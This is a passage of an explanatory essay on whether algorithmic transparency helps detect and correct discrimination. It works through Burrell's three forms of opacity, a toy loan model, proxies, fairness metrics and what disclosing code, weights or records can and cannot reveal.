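# Does Algorithmic Transparency Help Detect and Correct Discrimination? Burrell's Account of Opacity and the Evidence Since

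## How models classify people, and what counts as discrimination

Algorithmic transparency means opening some part of an automated decision system to scrutiny, such as its code, data or results. Lenders, employers and public authorities use these systems to sort people, and many of the systems use machine learning, in which a computer derives the sorting rule from past cases. One argument for transparency is that it would make discrimination easier to find and stop. Opacity is the opposite of transparency, and it means that people affected by a decision, or examining it, cannot tell how or why the system reached it. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to secrecy, the specialist skill needed to read code, and a mismatch between statistical optimisation and human reasoning.

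### A small loan model

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default, that is, fail to repay. It knows three things about each of them: how many payments they missed in the past two years, how many years of credit history they have, and what percentage of past loans went bad in their ZIP code (the US postal area). Each of these inputs is a feature. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, a number that sets how much the feature pushes the output up or down, and adds up the results:

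risk score = 30 + 15 × (missed payments) − 2 × (years of credit history) + 1 × (ZIP code's default rate in per cent)

The lender also needs a threshold. Suppose it refuses everyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant with one missed payment, four years of credit history and a home in a ZIP code where 12% of loans defaulted scores 30 + 15 − 8 + 12 = 49, so the lender refuses the loan. The same person in a ZIP code with a default rate of 2% scores 39 and gets the loan.

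People at the lender choose the threshold, but the weights normally come from training. In the lending case that Gillis and Spiess (2019) describe in *Big Data and Discrimination*, an algorithm takes in past loans, with a record of who defaulted, and produces a function that relates characteristics such as income and credit score to the probability of default. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) explain the steps in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, using hiring as their example. People assemble a dataset with one row for each past case, and they choose the outcome to predict and the features that can be used to predict it. A procedure then searches for the combination of features that best predicts the outcome, and people check the result on cases held back from the search. People exercise little judgement during the search itself, because the features included and their weights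 depend on correlations in the data.

Past decisions shape those data. A lender learns who repays only from the people it lent to. If it seldom lent to some group, it has few records for predicting whether members of that group will repay.

The example involves two programs that people often confuse, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the trainer and the screener. The trainer is the code that does the fitting. The screener is the trained model, which here consists of three weights and a starting value of 30. A trained model's logic is the rules, weights or internal computations that turn its inputs into an output. The trainer's code does not contain this logic, and the same code would produce different weights if run on another bank's records. Kleinberg and colleagues also hold that nobody can determine what an algorithm will do by reading its code; one has to run it. That is a mathematical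 fact about programs in general, but a person can still work out a three-feature sum on paper. Much of the dispute over transparency concerns models somewhere between that sum and the general case.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination law protects people on listed grounds, called protected attributes. For credit in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which Congress extended in 1976, lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of certain consumer rights. In the European Union, *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) covers racial and ethnic origin and applies to goods and services available to the public.

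The directive defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people of a given origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies the rule and the means are appropriate and necessary. The rough equivalents in American law are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

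If the lender's formula had a fourth term, adding 10 points for Black applicants, that would be direct discrimination, and anyone who saw the formula would spot it. The actual formula has no such term, but its ZIP code feature may still lead the lender to refuse more Black applicants, and the lender then has to justify using that feature. A gap in outcomes raises the question of discrimination but does not by itself prove it. The gap can still help a claimant, because the directive lets national rules accept statistical evidence. Once a claimant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. A claimant can therefore start a case before anyone outside the lender has seen the model.

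Whether American credit law prohibits indirect discrimination, also called disparate impact, is disputed. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes most of ECOA's regulations, declared that the act does not cover it. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), notes that the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under employment and housing law but has never ruled on whether ECOA allows them. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Fair Lending Model* that courts have consistently found that ECOA prohibits disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). In October two organisations sued to overturn it, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration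 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the plaintiffs' counsel. Law360 counted this as the second such suit in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

The new rule still forbids neutral criteria that stand in for a protected attribute, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or harm a group. This requirement limits what inspection can achieve, because inspectors can't tell from a weight of 1 on the ZIP code feature why anyone included that feature.

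### Proxies, and why deleting the attribute fails

A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about a protected attribute. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) give the name on a résumé as an example of a single feature that reveals sex, and a person's browsing history as an example of a combination. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works for the lending company Upstart, writes that ZIP codes, surnames and occupations are commonly suspected proxies in lending, and that length of credit history can stand in for age. Two of the three features in the small loan model could therefore be proxies.

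The simplest precaution is to delete the protected attribute from the data. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, calls this "blindness" and reports that researchers have a low opinion of it. The loan model, whose data contain no column for race, shows why. Suppose the town has a north side, where the ZIP code's default rate is 12%, and a south side, where it is 2%. Of the applicants from group B, 80% live in the north; of those from group A, 20% do. Among applicants with one missed payment and four years of credit history, those in the north score 49 and those in the south score 39. If the housing pattern holds among these applicants, the lender refuses 80% of those from group B and 20% of those from group A, even though they all have the same credit record.

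*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out that if default was correlated with group membership in the past records, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association, even if nobody intended it. Deleting the ZIP code as well may only shift weight to occupation, or to several features that each seem harmless alone. Ceccon and colleagues therefore measure proxies jointly. They train a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the other features and score its predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Averages can also mislead. Sharma imagines a yes-or-no feature that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for a few of its members. A "yes" identifies those few as members with certainty, even though the feature reveals little about the group overall.

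*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* uses Tschantz's distinction between a feature's capacity to act as a proxy and a model's actual use of it as one. An examiner can detect the capacity from the data alone, but needs the trained model, or at least the chance to run it, to establish use.

Gillis and Spiess warn that forbidding a model to use certain inputs does not ensure equal prices and can even widen the gaps between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example from college admissions. If teachers write weaker letters for Black students than their later grades warrant, only a model with access to race can learn to correct for the letters. Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025), in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, found a related problem in about 80,000 personal loans from a major US online lending platform. Lending models of this kind typically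 exclude race and sex, yet disparities between groups remained. The researchers traced them to miscalibration, meaning that predicted risk did not match actual risk for some groups.

### Two ways to compare groups

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups. The other common measure compares errors. In the loan model, a "positive" is a person the model predicts will default, so a false positive is someone the lender refuses who would have repaid. The false positive rate is the share of people the lender refuses among all those who would have repaid.

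The counts below are invented. Each group has 100 applicants, and 20 in group A and 50 in group B would default.

| Model | Group | Would repay | Of these, refused | Would default | Of these, refused | Approval rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 25% |
| 1 | B | 50 | 5 | 50 | 35 | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | A | 80 | 8 | 20 | 16 | 76% | 10% |
| 2 | B | 50 | 5 | 50 | 40 | 55% | 10% |

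Model 1 passes demographic parity, but it refuses creditworthy people in group A two and a half times as often as those in group B. Model 2 has equal false positive rates. It also catches 80% of defaulters in each group, so it meets the stricter standard that *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) defines as equalised odds. But its approval rates for the two groups are 55% and 76%, a ratio of 0.72, which would fail the four-fifths rule. Under that rule, which *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes as the dominant American legal test for adverse impact, a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's.

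The conflict comes from the different default rates. A lender could have equal approval rates and equal false positive rates, for instance by refusing 8 people who would repay and 17 who would default in group A, and 5 who would repay and 20 who would default in group B. It would then refuse 85% of the defaulters in group A and 40% in group B. When default rates differ, a model can meet both demographic parity and equalised odds only if it refuses people who would repay at the same rate as people who would default.

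Calculating the approval rates in the table requires only the lender's decisions and the applicants' groups. The false positive rate is harder to calculate in practice because it also depends on whether refused applicants would have repaid, which nobody observes in lending.

Neither measure is a legal finding. Fairness research often equates disparate treatment with the use of a protected variable and disparate impact with unequal outcomes, but *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) criticises both as too simple. *Algorithmic Fairness* even uses the name "disparate treatment" for a formula that compares one group's rate of favourable outcomes with the overall rate, a comparison that a lawyer would call evidence of disparate impact.

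### What a lender could disclose

A demand that the lender be "transparent" could mean any of five things.

1. Source code. An examiner would see how the trainer searches for weights, and perhaps which features people excluded beforehand.
2. The trained model. This is the formula with its weights. An examiner could read it, or feed it made-up applicants and watch the score change.
3. Training data. These would show who is missing from the records, which outcome the lender chose to predict, and how closely ZIP code follows race.
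4. Explanations of single decisions. The refused applicant might learn that one missed payment added 15 points, or that a score ten points lower would have brought approval. Neither statement tells the applicant how other people fared.
5. Test results by group. These are tables like the one above, or the records from which others can compute part of them. Black and colleagues cite a long-standing case: the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, a law of 1975, requires lenders to publish data on individual mortgages, to help identify discriminatory patterns.

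Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination can be easier to prove in an algorithm than in a human manager, who may not know his own reasons, mainly because investigators can examine stored training data and experiment with the model. They add that the law must require firms to keep this material and hand it over.

### Finding discrimination and removing it

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors and found that American lenders already review features one by one, often sorting them into green, yellow and red lists, to guard against disparate treatment. Lenders then also test the riskiest models for outcomes by group. Feature review examines part of a model's logic, but lenders can test outcomes without examining that logic.

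Detecting discrimination does not show a lender how to correct it. Grazioso et al. (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, classify repairs in the conventional way, by whether they change the data, the training objective or the finished model's predictions. The small lender could rebuild its records, retrain with a penalty for unequal outcomes, or adjust the scores afterwards. Some repairs require no understanding of the model's weights. Raising the threshold for group B from 40 to 50 would narrow the approval gap even if nobody knew what caused it, but the lender would then be treating applicants differently because of their group, which is direct discrimination on its face. Other repairs are based on the model's logic and still fail, as when the lender drops the ZIP code and the retrained model uses another proxy.

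Does seeing a model's logic help people find discrimination they would otherwise miss? Once they have found it, does seeing the logic help them remove it?

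## Burrell's three forms of opacity

Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) is about systems that classify or rank, such as spam filters, fraud detectors, search engines and credit scores. She argued that the word "opacity" covered three different problems: secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between how machine learning works and how people reason. Because these problems have different causes, a remedy for one may not help with another. To show the mismatch, she ran two small machine-learning programs and examined what they had learned.

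### Secrecy

Companies and public bodies often hide how their systems work. Some want to keep a method from competitors. Others expect people to game the system if they know how it works. For example, if an email provider published its spam filter's rules, spammers would write messages to get round them. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whose book *The Black Box Society* (2015) Burrell draws on, argued that secrecy can also shield firms from regulation. A company that breaks the rules, manipulates its customers or discriminates against some of them can cite trade secrets to keep investigators out.

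The remedy for secrecy is disclosure, which a regulator can compel if the firm refuses. If publication would do real harm, a trusted auditor could examine the system confidentially on the public's behalf.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, adapt Burrell's typology and point out that people may not know that a system exists, let alone how it works. Many consumers do not know that certain companies score them, often because those companies serve other businesses. Selbst and Barocas add that a firm gets trade-secret protection only if it deliberately restricts disclosure, which gives it a legal reason to conceal how its system works.

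They are less sympathetic to the argument that secrecy is needed to prevent gaming. Whether people can game a system depends on its features, and some attempts to game it change the outcome it is meant to predict. In the small loan model, an applicant who learns that each missed payment takes 15 points off their score can respond by paying on time, and the lender has no reason to mind. An applicant can change the ZIP code default rate used in their score only by moving or lying about their address. The fear of gaming is therefore a weaker justification for secrecy in lending than in spam filtering.

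### Code that few people can read

Even if the lender published its source code, most of its applicants could not read it. Burrell called this technical illiteracy. Code must be more exact than writing meant for people, and reading it is a specialist skill. She proposes education so that more of the public can judge the systems that affect their lives. Larsson et al. (2022), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, find the focus on coding ability too narrow and draw instead on broader research into literacy.

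Education of this kind would do only a little to expose discrimination. Selbst and Barocas consider some programming training the minimum for reading code and doubt that it is always enough. The trainer's code does not contain the model's weights, so even an applicant who could read every line would not learn how much the ZIP code counted.

### A mismatch with human reasoning

Secrecy and technical illiteracy can make many kinds of decision hard to understand, with or without machine learning. Burrell's most distinctive claim is that a third form of opacity remains even when an expert has full access to the system. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel quotes her description of a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation".

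Each feature adds a dimension. The loan model has three, which a person can keep in mind at once, but Burrell was thinking of models with thousands. People may be able to understand the code and the data of such a model separately, but the interaction between them is hard to follow, because training on the data changes the rule that the program applies. Burrell allowed that a machine-learning model could be simple enough to follow almost completely, but she thought such a model would rarely be useful, because accurate models are unavoidably somewhat complex.

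Burrell discussed three responses. Developers can build simpler models, for instance by using fewer features. Institutions can avoid machine learning in critical domains. Researchers can measure whether a system discriminates without asking why it decides as it does. An outcome audit does this by comparing the system's results across groups or matched cases.

Only using the simpler model makes the logic easier to read. Avoiding machine learning returns the decision to people, who may not know their own reasons, as Kleinberg and colleagues said of the hiring manager.

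### The digit recogniser

One of Burrell's two programs recognises handwritten digits. It is a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of simple calculating units called nodes. Each image is 8 by 8 pixels, so the network has 64 inputs, each a number for how dark a pixel is. A "hidden" layer of 25 nodes sits between the inputs and the output. Each hidden node has its own weight for each input. It multiplies the inputs by these weights, adds the products and converts the sum into a signal. The output layer combines the 25 signals to predict which digit the image shows. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly to reduce errors on labelled examples.

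A person explaining how to tell digits apart would probably describe strokes, such as the upright bar of a 1, the closed oval of a 0 or the two loops of an 8. If the network worked like that, one hidden node might have large weights along an upright line of pixels, and another might have them around a ring. Burrell displayed the weights as images and saw no strokes that a person would name. The network had not split the task into parts that people recognise. Retraining the network produced different weights.

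Different weights after retraining do not prove that the network decides differently. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, notes that people can find it hard even to tell whether two networks have learned the same function, because a layer's weights can be arranged in so many equivalent ways. Burrell's 25 hidden nodes could be put in any of about 1.6 × 10²⁵ orders (25 × 24 × 23 and so on down to 1) without changing the network's answers, as long as each node kept its own connections. But because retraining can change what each node does, an auditor's notes on node 7 may be useless afterward.

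According to Creel, an expert who has a small network's weights and an input can trace every node's response and so predict the network's answer. Without further analysis, though, the expert still doesn't know why the network succeeds or how much each node contributes. Researchers now disagree about whether the units inside language models are just as hard to interpret.

The digit recogniser has limited relevance to discrimination. It does not classify people, and its inputs are pixels, which mean little individually. Selbst and Barocas point out that models for allocating credit and similar opportunities usually use features that experts chose, such as length of employment, so an examiner knows what each input represents. Burrell's spam filter is closer to these models because its inputs are words.

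### The spam filter

The filter is a support vector machine, a type of model whose training looks for the widest gap between two classes, here spam and legitimate email. Burrell used a linear version, which works like the loan model on a larger scale. It has a vocabulary of 1,899 words, each with a weight:

score = constant + the weights of all vocabulary words that appear in the email

If the score is above zero, the filter classifies the email as spam. Word order plays no part.

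Burrell checked the weight a spam filter gave to the word "Nigeria". Because many people associate the country with email fraud, a filter might learn to treat its name as a sign of spam, which could block messages from Nigerians writing about ordinary business. The weight was −0.001861, which counts very slightly towards classifying an email as legitimate. By comparison, "our" had a weight of 0.500810, about 269 times as large in magnitude, and "click" had a weight of 0.464474.

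Burrell called the finding reassuring, and it was in one narrow respect, since the filter does not penalise an email for naming Nigeria. The weight does not show whether other words that Nigerians use more often count against an email.

Burrell was less comfortable with explaining a classification by a short list of key words. Such lists, she wrote, are "at best incomplete and at worst false reassurance". Words as ordinary as "our" and "click" carry heavy weights, and the filter classifies an email by summing the weights of all its words. When she removed the mention of money and the word "please" from a scam email that the filter had classified as spam, the filter classified it as legitimate.

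A hypothetical example shows why this counts against short lists. Suppose an email contains ten suspicious words with a weight of 0.3 each, and the constant and the remaining words bring its total score down to 0.5. Deleting one suspicious word lowers the score to 0.2, so the email is still classified as spam. Deleting any two lowers it to −0.1, which lets the email through, and there are 45 such pairs. An explanation that names one pair is true in the sense that the email would have got through without those two words, but the same is true of the other 44 pairs. If one of the ten words is the name of a country, 36 of the 45 pairs don't include it.

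Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that explanations of a model's decision are almost never unique. They accept that explanations can in principle help uncover direct discrimination. But an explanation people can understand has to leave things out, and they warn that this risks "fairwashed" explanations, which make a model look fairer than it is. In the invented case, a company that did not want to mention the country could choose one of the 36 pairs without saying anything false.

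Burrell was reassured by just one of the filter's 1,899 weights. Her evidence is a close reading of two teaching examples, and the filter was trained on a dated collection of emails, so one trained on newer messages might weight the same words differently. She did not measure errors by sender group. Comparing false positive rates would have required legitimate emails from both Nigerian and other senders. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the filter was fair. Her examples make it plausible that inspecting even a small model can give false reassurance, but they don't show how often this happens.

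### Later revisions of the typology

Philosophers have since revised Burrell's categories, mostly by dividing up the kind of opacity that experts face. Creel sets secrecy and lack of skill aside and distinguishes three kinds of transparency, any of which a person can have without the others. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm that a system carries out, and structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

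Creel's clearest example of discrimination is the risk score that courts use in bail and sentencing decisions, which often relies on the number of prior arrests. If members of one race are more likely to be arrested for the same crime, the arrest data bring racial bias into the sentence. Creel holds that an examiner cannot identify this bias by looking at the algorithm or the code, and has to know how the data were collected, how they are distributed and how the software uses them. The same applies to Burrell's filter, whose weights record which words went with spam in one collection of emails, but not who wrote those emails or how they were selected.

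Facchini and Termine (2022), in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, criticize researchers on explainable AI who tend to treat linear models and rule-based systems as the standard of transparency. In their view, whether a system is opaque depends on who is using it and for what. A biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree (a chain of if-then questions) as opaque as a neural network, because neither reveals the mechanism.

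Facchini and Termine propose three categories of their own:

- Access opacity: people cannot locate or follow the parts of a system that matter for explaining and controlling its behaviour. Burrell's three forms become three causes of this, namely the designers' disclosure policy, the reader's skills and the system's complexity.
- Link opacity: a model used in science conveys too little about the thing it models, for instance about causes.
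- Semantic opacity: people cannot give a meaning to the information a model has stored, or to the steps of its inferences.

These categories help separate Burrell's two programs. The digit recogniser is semantically opaque, because its weights are only the numbers that kept its errors low. Each of the spam filter's weights has a plain meaning, the contribution of one word. But one cannot tell from the weights why "our" goes with spam, or whether the filter serves some senders worse than others. This closely resembles link opacity, though Facchini and Termine define that term for scientific research.

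Another line of work separates how a model was trained from how it produces an answer. Søgaard calls a network training-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say how its weights came from the training data. He calls it inference-opaque if they cannot say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. He relates this loosely to the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between how-opacity, which concerns the way a network changes in response to data, and what-opacity, which concerns what it has learned. Boge regards what-opacity as unique to deep (many-layered) neural networks. Søgaard replies that, if so, what-opacity must differ from inference-opacity, because people commonly attribute inference-opacity to other models too.

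To find where opacity comes from, Søgaard starts with models that most researchers consider transparent, such as a small decision tree or naive Bayes, a simple probability-based classifier. He then adds suspected causes one at a time and asks whether each makes the model opaque. Size is enough to make a model inference-opaque. One can explain how a model classified a short film review by saying that four positive words outweighed two negative ones, but this kind of explanation fails as reviews get longer and contain more relevant words than a person can remember.

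Researchers have kept adding to the list of causes. In *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) count eight sources of opacity in three groups. They agree with Burrell that the best remedy depends on the source.

### Is the spam filter opaque at all?

Anyone with the filter's 1,899 weights and its constant can look up any word and calculate any email's score by hand. The filter is a linear model, the kind that Facchini and Termine say researchers usually treat as transparent. A critic can therefore object that Burrell chose a poor example. People can read the whole filter and still not know what to make of it, which is a limit of interpretation more than of access.

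Selbst and Barocas supply terms for this objection by dividing Burrell's mismatch into two problems. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous and interdependent that people cannot follow them. It is nonintuitive when people can follow the rules but cannot make sense of why the relationships in them hold. They judge inscrutability by whether a person can simulate the model mentally, that is, work out what it would do with a given input.

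The filter does fairly well on this test. Because it is linear, a word adds the same amount to the score of every email that contains it. Someone who knows the weight of "click" knows exactly how adding "click" to an email will change its score. The only obstacle to simulating the whole model in one's head is the number of words.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Simplifying a model makes it less inscrutable, but Selbst and Barocas warn that a simple model can still defy intuition unless its developers used only features with an intuitive relationship to the outcome. They also recommend asking how the model was developed, including which options its developers rejected and what constraints they worked under, and they want developers to document these choices.

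Selbst and Barocas also warn that people who inspect a model for discrimination rely on intuition to judge from a description of its rules whether they are acceptable. Intuition will catch an obviously bad rule, such as one that adds ten risk points for Black applicants, but it is little help with a pattern that is merely strange, and machine learning is valued partly because it finds patterns that nobody would have thought of.

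Appealing to size, as Søgaard does with very large naive Bayes models, does little to defend Burrell, because her spam filter has only 1,899 weights and a single email uses only some of them. Size also doesn't explain why the filter's weights make sense one at a time while the digit recogniser's do not. If the recogniser has ten output nodes, one for each digit, it has 64 × 25 + 25 × 10 = 1,850 weights, nearly as many as the filter.

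As Facchini and Termine suggest, a better defence starts with what the examiner wants to find out. The filter is transparent to someone who wants to predict its verdict on one email, but not to someone who wants to know whether it blocks more legitimate mail from Nigeria than from elsewhere, because the answer depends on how people in different places write as well as on the weights. There is also no good way to summarise the weights for the second person. Mattioli and colleagues observe that a complete explanation of even an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its calculation, would usually be too much for a human to understand, and that an understandable one is only approximately correct.

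Burrell's warning about short lists of key words still holds despite the objection, but it does not mean that access is useless. An examiner with the full table of weights could look up every country name in the vocabulary and compare how each is weighted, which a list of five key words would not allow.

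## What a model's logic can show in theory

Someone who has every weight in Burrell's spam filter still cannot tell whether it blocks more legitimate mail from Nigerian senders than from other people. A short calculation shows what information is missing, and it applies to any model that adds up weighted features, including credit scores.

### The gap between two groups

In a linear model, a group's average score is the constant plus each weight times the group's average for that feature. Subtracting one group's average score from another's cancels the constant and leaves this:

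gap in average score = the sum, over all features, of weight × (feature's average in group 1 − feature's average in group 2)

An examiner can read the weights from the model. The averages are facts about people, and they have to come from somewhere else.

In the spam filter, a feature is 1 if a word appears in the message and 0 if it doesn't, so its average is the share of messages that contain the word. The weights below are Burrell's, but the frequencies are invented and describe legitimate mail only. Suppose all the other words in the vocabulary are equally common in both groups' messages.

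| Word | Weight | Nigerian senders | Other senders | Difference | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dollar | 0.323674 | 40% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.097 |
| please | 0.259571 | 70% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.078 |
| Nigeria | −0.001861 | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | −0.001 |
| Total | | | | | 0.174 |

The average legitimate message from a Nigerian sender scores 0.174 closer to spam than the average message from anyone else, even though the weight for "Nigeria" is almost zero. The gap comes from the words "dollar" and "please", which few people would check when looking for national bias. If both groups used those words equally often, the same weights would produce a gap of −0.001. If Nigerian senders used them less often, the gap would favour Nigerian senders.

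The size of a weight can also be misleading. In the small loan model, the ZIP code's default rate has a weight of only 1, compared with 15 for each missed payment. But 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in the north of the town, so the average default rate in their ZIP codes is 10% for group B and 4% for group A, which adds 6 points to the gap between the groups. If the lender recorded the rate as a fraction (0.12 instead of 12), the weight would become 100 and every decision would stay the same.

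If a model is nonlinear, the averages of single features are not enough to calculate a group's average score, because the effect of one feature can depend on another. An examiner has to multiply the model's score for each combination of features by the share of the group with that combination, then add up the results. Those shares still have to come from data on the population.

A gap in average scores is also different from a gap in false positive rates. Suppose every legitimate message scores −0.5 before the filter counts the three words. "Dollar" or "please" alone leaves the score below zero, but the two together raise it to about 0.08, so the filter classifies the message as spam. The false positive rate is then the share of legitimate messages that contain both words, which can't be calculated from the frequencies in the table. It could be anywhere from 10% to 40% for Nigerian senders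 and from zero to 10% for other senders. With the same weights and the same average gap, the filter might block 40% of legitimate mail from Nigerian senders and none from others, or 10% from each.

The data also have to describe the right people. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) cites records of police stops in New York City from 2004 to 2012. Black and Hispanic people made up 83% of those stopped and 52% of residents. Averages from such records describe only the people the police chose to stop. A lender's records of past borrowers similarly leave out everyone it refused.

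Someone with a suitable sample of messages, the senders' groups and the filter's decisions could count each group's false positives without seeing any weights. The weights show how much each feature contributes to the gap between groups, so a developer who wanted to narrow the gap in the table would know to start with "dollar" and "please".

### A weight on race that narrows a gap

A large weight can also remove a gap. If the weight for "Nigeria" were −0.35, the word would contribute −0.175 and cancel the contributions of the other two words. An examiner who wanted the country's name to have a neutral weight would approve the filter with the gap and object to the one without it. The cancellation works only on average, because half of the Nigerian senders' messages don't mention the country and get no benefit.

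The same thing can happen with a protected attribute. Take the admissions example from Kleinberg and colleagues, in which teachers write weaker letters for Black students than their later grades warrant. Suppose a college rates letters out of 10 and predicts grades with this formula:

predicted grade = 40 + 5 × (letter rating)

Black applicants' letters average 6 and white applicants' letters average 7, but both groups go on to earn the same grades. The formula puts Black applicants 5 points behind on average. Adding a term with a weight of 5 that averages 1 among Black applicants and 0 among white applicants raises Black applicants' average score by 5 points and closes the gap.

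Anyone who rejected formulas for putting a weight on race would reject the more accurate of these two. No one can tell from the weight alone whether it does good or harm. If teachers wrote equally fair letters for everyone, the same 5 points would create a gap.

Kleinberg and colleagues think the law is not entirely clear on this example. Kroll and colleagues also accept that letting an algorithm use a protected attribute can make outcomes fairer. They note that allowing this may require a change in legal doctrine, because the law often presumes that such use is harmful.

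### Direct use of a protected attribute

A reader can tell from a linear model's weights, without data on the population, whether the model uses a protected attribute directly. If two applicants differ only in that attribute, their scores differ by exactly its weight.

Some other kinds of model are just as easy to check. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a complete model that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years, using three rules that a computer learned from Florida data. The model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. A reader can see that a 19-year-old man with no record gets a worse prediction than a woman of the same age with no record. The rules don't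 show how many men and women the model wrongly flags.

A model's direct use of a protected attribute can matter less in practice than its logic suggests. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) prove that wherever a proxy for the attribute exists, two models can be built that make the same decision for every person consistent with known facts about the population, even though only one model depends on the attribute. Their example uses a German credit dataset in which no single woman is borrowing to buy a car.

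A lender could apply either of two rules to the people in that dataset. One approves single people who want a car loan, and the other approves single men who want a car loan. Both approve the same applicants because no single woman in the data wants a car loan. An audit of those outcomes could not tell the rules apart, but anyone who read them would see that only the second mentions sex. Only the first rule would approve a single woman who later asked for a car loan.

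Sonna and Grastien conclude that checking for direct use of a protected attribute is too narrow a test. They examine the smallest sets of features that guarantee a decision. They also count such a set as discriminatory if every real person who fits it has the same protected attribute. In their example, a man called Yahya gets a good credit rating for reasons that do not mention sex but could apply only to men.

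Outcomes can also hide a model's effects on a group. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model may favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that the two effects cancel. Suppose group B's applicants in the loan model miss 0.4 fewer payments on average than group A's, which lowers their average score by 6 points, while their ZIP codes raise it by 6 points. If credit histories are equally long, the groups' average scores are equal. But an applicant in the north, where most of group B lives, still scores 10 points worse than someone in the south with the same credit record.

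To detect such cases, Ferrara uses Shapley values to calculate how much each feature contributed to each person's result. He then trains a second model to predict people's groups from these contributions. If the second model does better than chance, he concludes that the original model treats the groups differently.

This is a strict standard. If group B really does miss fewer payments, that feature's contributions alone will help the second model predict the group, even though most people would regard missed payments as a fair basis for lending, so someone still has to decide which differences are justified.

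### Disclosing the code

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair.

Publishing the code is insufficient, partly because the training code does not contain the model's weights. People who read the published code also can't be sure that the organisation actually used it in their case. Some systems keep learning, so the rule may change before anyone finishes analysing it.

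"Accountable Algorithms" argues that disclosure is often unnecessary because an organisation can prove things about a system it keeps secret. The organisation first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Nobody else can read the contents, and the organisation cannot change them later without detection. It then provides a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the contents is true without revealing anything else.

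Kroll and colleagues apply this to the US diversity visa lottery. The State Department could commit to its software before the draw, then prove afterwards that the same software, run on the applications it had received, produced the announced results.

The method can certify any property that a second program can check. A lender could prove that its model ignores race without showing anyone the weights. But the small loan model would pass that test despite its unequal refusal rates. A more useful proof would show that approval rates for two groups in a fixed set of applications differ by less than some limit, although somebody would have to choose the limit and make sure the applications were genuine. Kroll and colleagues leave the choice of standard to policymakers and accept that ignoring an attribute does not guarantee fairness.

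Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, objects that constraints developers set in advance can't guarantee an unbiased result, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. The group-gap formula supports this objection, since those processes determine the differences between the groups' averages. Kim wants people to keep auditing what algorithms actually do.

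Kroll and colleagues are sceptical of black-box audits, which examine only a system's inputs and outputs. They call this the least powerful way to understand a system, since testers who can see the code can search for faults more effectively. That is a good argument for giving auditors access to the code, but auditors would still need results on real people.

Kroll and colleagues also suggest that *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case about promotions, may prevent an organisation from changing an algorithm after an audit finds a disparate impact. Kim disagrees, arguing that the case concerned an employer that acted against identifiable people because of race. On that reading, organisations can still revise an algorithm for future decisions.

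### Keeping the records

Kleinberg and colleagues are more hopeful about proving discrimination if the law makes organisations keep their models and training data for investigators. Investigators could then get the averages as well as the weights from those records, as long as they also know which group each person belongs to.

The purpose is to trace an observed gap to its source. Kleinberg and colleagues list several possibilities:

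- The trained model uses a protected attribute explicitly.
- The outcome that people chose to predict puts a group at a disadvantage.
- The available inputs put the group at a disadvantage.
- The model predicts the chosen outcome badly.
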